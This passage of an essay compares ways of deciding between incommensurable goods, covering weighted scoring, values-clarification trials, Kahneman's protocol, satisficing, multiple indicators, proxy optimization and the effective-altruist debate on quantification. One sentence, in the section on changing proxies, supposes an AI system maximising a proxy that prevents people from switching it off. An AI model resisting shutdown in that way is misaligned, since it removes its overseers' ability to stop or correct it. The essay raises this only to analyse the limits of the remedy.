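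Some critics say that adding points for income to points for friends is like adding kilograms to hours. The weights are meant to solve this by converting each good into a common score, but the conversion rate comes from Maria's preferences and may change along the scale. For example, she might give up a lot of money to see her friends monthly instead of never, but very little to see them daily instead of weekly.

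The scores are proxies too. Her 3 for friends after the move stands for a few visits a year, some phone calls and a guess about people she hasn't met. If she raised it to 5 because she expected to make new friends, the friends column would need about 38% of the weight for staying at home to score higher. The columns also overlap, since part of her security at home is that her friends would take her in. The guide suggests listening for the reply "it depends", which can reveal this kind of overlap.

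A single score can matter as much as the weights. In the guide's worked example, a change of weights puts option C ahead of option A, 83 points to 82.5. But the guide, apparently by mistake, gives C a score of 40 on one criterion when it introduces the scores and 80 when it applies the weights. With a score of 40, C would have lost under both sets of weights.

### Whether weighing exercises help people choose

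Some of the best evidence on such exercises comes from medicine, where the right treatment often depends on what a patient cares about. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 methods that ask people to do something explicit, such as rating side effects or listing pros and cons. The comparison groups did no exercise, or just got information and encouragement to think about what mattered to them.

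In the 11 studies that could be combined, people who did an exercise were about 4 percentage points less likely to choose against their stated values, and they felt slightly less conflicted. Methods that calculated which treatment best fitted a person's ratings did better than other methods at reducing choices against stated values.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a patient who rates what matters and then picks the highest-scoring treatment will naturally make a choice that matches the ratings, even if the ratings left out something important. Regret is a more independent test, but the results for it are mixed. One method reduced regret among 156 people with prostate cancer, while another made no difference among 374 women choosing treatment for abnormal bleeding. Many of the trials also used imaginary decisions.

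In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024), Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues asked 282 people to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. All of them had had other kinds of cancer. One group did no exercise to clarify their values before choosing, and another ranked six features of the treatments. A third compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments, such as one with severe side effects and a high certainty of success and one with few side effects and a low certainty. A computer used the third group's answers to work out which features mattered most to them.

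People who compared the pairs felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted than the others. Their choices did fit their values better than in the group that had done no exercise. But the researchers devised this measure after collecting the data, and they worked out values from the comparisons for people who compared the pairs and from a simple ranking for the other two groups. Part of the improvement may therefore come from measuring values differently.

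### Delaying intuition

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony keep the separate scores but drop the weights. Their Mediating Assessments Protocol, which they describe in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, is for choices such as whether to buy another company. It has three steps:

1. Before weighing the evidence, the decision makers list a handful of attributes that matter.
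2. They rate each attribute using only the evidence about that attribute, and try not to influence one another.
3. They discuss the decision as a whole only when they can see all the ratings together, unless they find something that rules the option out, such as accounting fraud.

People using the protocol make the final decision by judgement. Kahneman said in an interview published in the NZ Herald that an essential purpose of the protocol was "to delay intuition". People form an impression early, and it affects how they interpret later facts. An investor who has just seen an impressive product, for instance, may think more highly of the company's managers.

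Maria could start by listing pay after rent, security, friends and daily work. She could rate the work after talking to people who do it, and ask someone who knows the city to rate the neighbourhood without telling them which way she leans. The protocol's designers also recommend comparing each case with known ones. A venture capital firm that uses their approach asks whether a founder belongs with the best founders it has met or with the second-best quarter. Maria could ask whether her social life after the move would be more like her best year or her first lonely months in her present city.

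The protocol grew out of research on interviews. In 1956 Kahneman found that Israeli army interviewers' overall impressions of recruits were poor predictors of the recruits' success. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and the average score predicted performance better. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted performance best.

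There is much less evidence for strategic decisions. Members of the venture capital firm said the protocol saved time and pointed to several investments where they thought it had helped. But people often like a procedure they have just adopted, and Kahneman and his co-authors say that the protocol's quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

They advise against explicit weights partly because executives reject anything that makes the decision mechanical. Leaving out the weights may help persuade executives to adopt the protocol, but it doesn't make their final judgement more accurate. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (2022) notes that simple rules for combining scores are often at least as accurate as people, and asks whether each evaluator should see all of each applicant's attributes or just one. Neumann et al. (2021) gave people a short lesson on the advantages of decision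 rules. More of them used a rule afterwards and their predictions improved, but the effect soon wore off.

A better argument for the protocol is that attributes may interact. A low score for friends may matter more if the job is also insecure, and simply adding the scores can't show this. Still, the army result suggests counting the late intuition as one more score rather than letting it overrule all the others.

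### Calculating and then following the gut

Some members of the rationalist community, an online movement interested in better reasoning, recommend doing the calculation, throwing it away and then following intuition, which the calculation is supposed to improve. Maria may feel drawn to an extra $15,000 a year until she works out that higher rent would cost $1,000 a month, leaving $3,000 a year before tax. She can then forget the exact figures, because the raise no longer feels large. Falkovich's dating spreadsheet helped him in a similar way.

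It can be hard to tell whether a gut feeling comes from knowledge or bias. Maria can check for one bias by reversing the choice. She imagines that she already lives in the new city on the higher salary, and that someone offers her a job near her present friends that pays $15,000 a year less. If she would refuse that move as well, she is probably reluctant to move at all, and her friends aren't the main reason for staying.

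Little direct evidence supports the advice, though the army interviewers' late ratings count in its favour. But when formulas were compared with people, the people usually had the same facts as the formula and often did worse, so ignoring the formula's result can mean losing the more accurate answer.

It seems wiser to keep the calculation and investigate any disagreement between it and the person's feeling. If moving scores higher in the table and Maria is disappointed, she can add what she left out, but she should also ask whether she would have looked for it if staying had scored higher. Her feeling may still be right even if she can't name what is missing, because some of what people value is hard to put into words. How far she should trust the feeling then depends on whether she has had a chance to learn from similar choices.

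### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. When several goods have no common unit, a person can satisfice by setting a threshold for each and accepting an option that passes them all, which requires no weights. One of Simon's examples was someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is.

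If Maria requires a score of at least 5 on everything, staying passes and moving fails on friends. If she raises the income threshold to 6, both fail, and she has to lower a threshold or find another option, such as asking the new employer to let her work from her present city one week a month. With a weighted table, she might never have asked, because one option would still have scored highest.

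Satisficing can also save a lot of searching. Suppose that Maria is looking for a flat, that each one she views is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100, and that she can take any flat at the end of its viewing. If she takes the first flat above 80, she will view five on average, and the one she takes will have an average quality of 90. If she always views exactly five and takes the best, the average is only 83. But about one search in ten will take more than ten viewings if she uses the threshold. She also needs some idea of what flats are like, since with a threshold of 99 she would be looking for months.

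A moderate threshold also gives some protection against a proxy with heavy-tailed errors, because she doesn't have to hold out for an extreme score.

But a threshold still involves a trade-off, even if it is harder to see. If Maria requires a 5 for friends, she turns down a job that scores 4.9, however much it pays. If she requires only a 3, both of her options pass, and she has no rule for choosing between them. Thresholds make most sense where falling short would be especially bad, as when someone couldn't pay the rent. The UK government uses them to shorten long lists. Officials rate each choice red, amber or green on factors critical to success and drop anything red. They turn to weights only when no remaining choice clearly dominates.

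### Using several indicators

Another way to rely less on a flawed number is to use several. Suppose that Maria picks the best of a hundred choirs by averaging several reviews, and that each review has its own independent error, as large as the real differences between choirs. If *n* is the number of reviews, the correlation between the average review and her enjoyment is

*√(n / (n + 1))*

Multiplying this by 2.51, the value of the best choir, gives the enjoyment she can expect:

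| Independent reviews of each choir | Expected good of the top-rated choir |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 2.24 |
| 9 | 2.38 |

The first few extra reviews help most, and reviewers often make the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because they all care more about the concert hall than the company, even a thousand reviews are no more accurate together than two independent ones. A researcher measuring companionship would therefore learn more by adding a friend's report to a loneliness score than by adding ten similar questions.

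Several indicators are also harder to game than one, though people can still neglect whatever none of them covers. Neth makes this point about machine learning, where researchers sometimes use a set of proxies and try to do well on all of them. Adding more proxies won't capture an important feature that nobody can measure.

Someone also has to decide what to do when the indicators disagree. The UK government tells officials to present a table with separate entries for the costs and benefits that have a price, those that don't, the risks, the effect on public finances, and who gains or loses. Ministers can then see what a single total would hide. They can also emphasise whichever entry suits them, so it helps to agree beforehand which results would count against a project.

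### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

Thresholds and extra indicators limit the harm from relying on a proxy, but people who keep pursuing the same numbers can still lose things those numbers don't measure. Neth considers three remedies and finds serious problems with each.

The first way is to avoid proxies by starting from preferences. The theorem about utility functions showed that people whose preferences meet certain conditions already act as if they were maximising one. Neth objects that this gives very little guidance, because a person can have consistent preferences for things that aren't worth having.

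The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out a version of this using the *sensitivity* of each feature, which is how much value it adds for the resources it uses:

*sensitivity of feature i = (∂u/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ)*

Here *u* is the true value, *c* the cost and *sᵢ* the amount of the feature. Suppose an extra hour would do Maria the most good with friends and the least good at work. Her proxy should then count only those two features. She moves hours from work to friends, keeping everything else constant, until some other pair has the highest and lowest sensitivities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this process leads to the best attainable state if their Compactness condition holds.

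Maria could find the sensitivities only by measuring the true value, and if she could do that she wouldn't need a proxy. She would also have to hold features constant that she may be unable to measure. The result is still useful as a rule of thumb, because people can often tell which part of their life is most neglected.

In Neth's third remedy, "chill optimization", people use the best proxy they can find, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better one. This demands less than the first two remedies because people need to know only whether things are improving, not how good they are. In the example of happiness and beauty, people who start with 3 of each and stop when the total peaks get nearly all the possible value. If they notice the decline only when happiness has reached 4, they have gained nothing.

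The harm can be hard to notice in time. It may take years to appear, as it might if Maria gradually lost touch with her friends. Its cause may also be unclear, since a person who feels worse after a year of overtime may be ill or grieving. Contracts or legal duties may oblige managers to continue. Neth also applies the remedy to AI systems that maximise a proxy, where the remedy works only if the system doesn't prevent people from switching it off.

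Changing the proxy and stopping in time both rely on some sense of the true good. That isn't circular, because sensing whether things are getting better or worse requires much less than measuring how good they are. The walker who asks every few months whether she feels less stiff uses this sense to stay in control of her step count. Value capture is a bigger threat, because if the number has changed what she cares about, she may judge her life by her ten thousand steps a day and conclude that all is well. She could protect herself by writing down at the start what the steps are for and what would make her stop, or by asking a friend who doesn't count steps.

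### The dispute among effective altruists

Effective altruists compare causes as different as malaria, education and animal suffering, so they have argued about these methods for years. In *Passive vs. rational vs. quantified* (2013), GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, distinguished three ways of deciding, using the example of buying a printer. A *passive* buyer takes the first one that turns up. A *rational* buyer compares speed, size, price and reviews, asks friends, and makes a judgement. A *quantified* buyer converts everything into dollars, including the desk space and the time lost to repairs, and buys the printer with the highest total.

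GiveWell defended the rational approach. It had found cost-effectiveness estimates valuable for exposing hidden assumptions, but it gave two reasons against relying on them alone to make decisions. First, one wrong or missing figure can ruin the whole estimate. Second, converting solid facts into a common unit can mix them with guesses. For example, someone buying a printer may know that it is too big for the desk, but would have to invent a price for the space.

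In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that giving intuition the last word tends to lower accuracy. He cited a forecasting tournament in which formulas that combined many people's forecasts did much better than the individual forecasters. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, replied that combining many people's judgements is different from combining one person's beliefs. He accepted that formulas often beat intuition when there are enough past cases to fit them to, but doubted that they do when there aren't.

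Karnofsky was right about the tournament, but his second point is weaker. Dawes's equal weights did well without being fitted to past cases. But Dawes added up a few facts known to point in the right direction, while a cost-effectiveness estimate often multiplies a series of guesses, which makes errors grow quickly.

Nick Beckstead complained that Karnofsky's printer example made the quantified approach look worse than it is, because buyers soon learn whether a printer works. Donors rarely find out how much good they have done, so they get little feedback to improve their intuition. He suggested the quality of teaching at a college as a fairer comparison, and pointed out that people who use numbers can also consult friends. Karnofsky answered that he had deliberately chosen a case where full quantification was plainly a bad idea, to show that being rational doesn't require it.

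Another commenter argued that rough estimates are valuable when options differ enormously, and some arithmetic supports this. Suppose the estimate for each of two charities is the product of five independent guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If nothing else is known about the charities, the one with a 30% higher estimate will be better only about 55% of the time. A charity with a tenfold higher estimate will be better about 85% of the time, and one with a thousandfold higher estimate almost always.

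Later defenders of numbers in the movement argue that a calculation can be used as evidence, and they accuse critics of assuming that people must either follow it or ignore it. If a calculation implies that people should steal, it probably contains a mistake, much like a proof that 1 equals 0. But they think ignoring numbers is worse. Their standard example is that training a guide dog costs about $50,000, while surgery for trachoma, an eye infection, costs about $50. The comparison makes the surgery look better than it is, because the surgery mostly prevents further loss of sight and doesn't restore it. But the difference in cost is a thousandfold, so the conclusion can hold even if the estimates are far off.

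Using good judgement informed by numbers is a reasonable position but not a very specific one. Two people can both claim to do this while one overrules every estimate the other accepts. The position becomes more useful when people say in advance what would lead them to overrule a number, for example that it leaves out a harm or that nobody can support it.

Some argue, more boldly, that refusing to quantify means refusing to think about trade-offs. Donors who fund one cause can't give the same money to another, so they have to treat one as more important whether or not they write down a number. Those who won't estimate the suffering of shrimp, for example, usually end up counting it as zero, which on this view is worse than using a rough estimate.

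The point about zero is a good one, and it applies to Maria's friendships if she leaves them out of her spreadsheet because she can't price them. But the claim as a whole goes too far. Without using a number, she can think hard about whether she would rather have the money or see her friends every week. Comparing the two lives directly may even help, because she keeps details that a score would remove. If she stays, her choice shows at most that $15,000 wasn't enough, not an exact exchange rate between money and friendship.

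Critics also object that many estimates are just feelings expressed as numbers. Defenders reply that a number is at least easier to challenge, which is true if its author explains where it came from. Other critics prefer to suspend judgement when an estimate would be arbitrary, and to choose for other reasons, such as keeping a promise or following a moral rule they trust. This is a way of facing the trade-off, though it doesn't remove it, and nobody has shown that an arbitrary number would lead to a better choice.

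The disagreement is sharpest over causes with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Defenders of quantification argue that even if the estimate for such a cause has only a 1% chance of being right, the cause may still be far better than ordinary charity. But a donor who searches many speculative causes for the highest estimate is doing what Maria did with the choirs, and may choose the cause whose benefit is most overestimated. The errors here can also be far larger. Lowering every estimate by the same factor wouldn't help, since the order would stay the same. The donor would need to lower the least certain estimates most, and deciding how uncertain each one is takes judgement.
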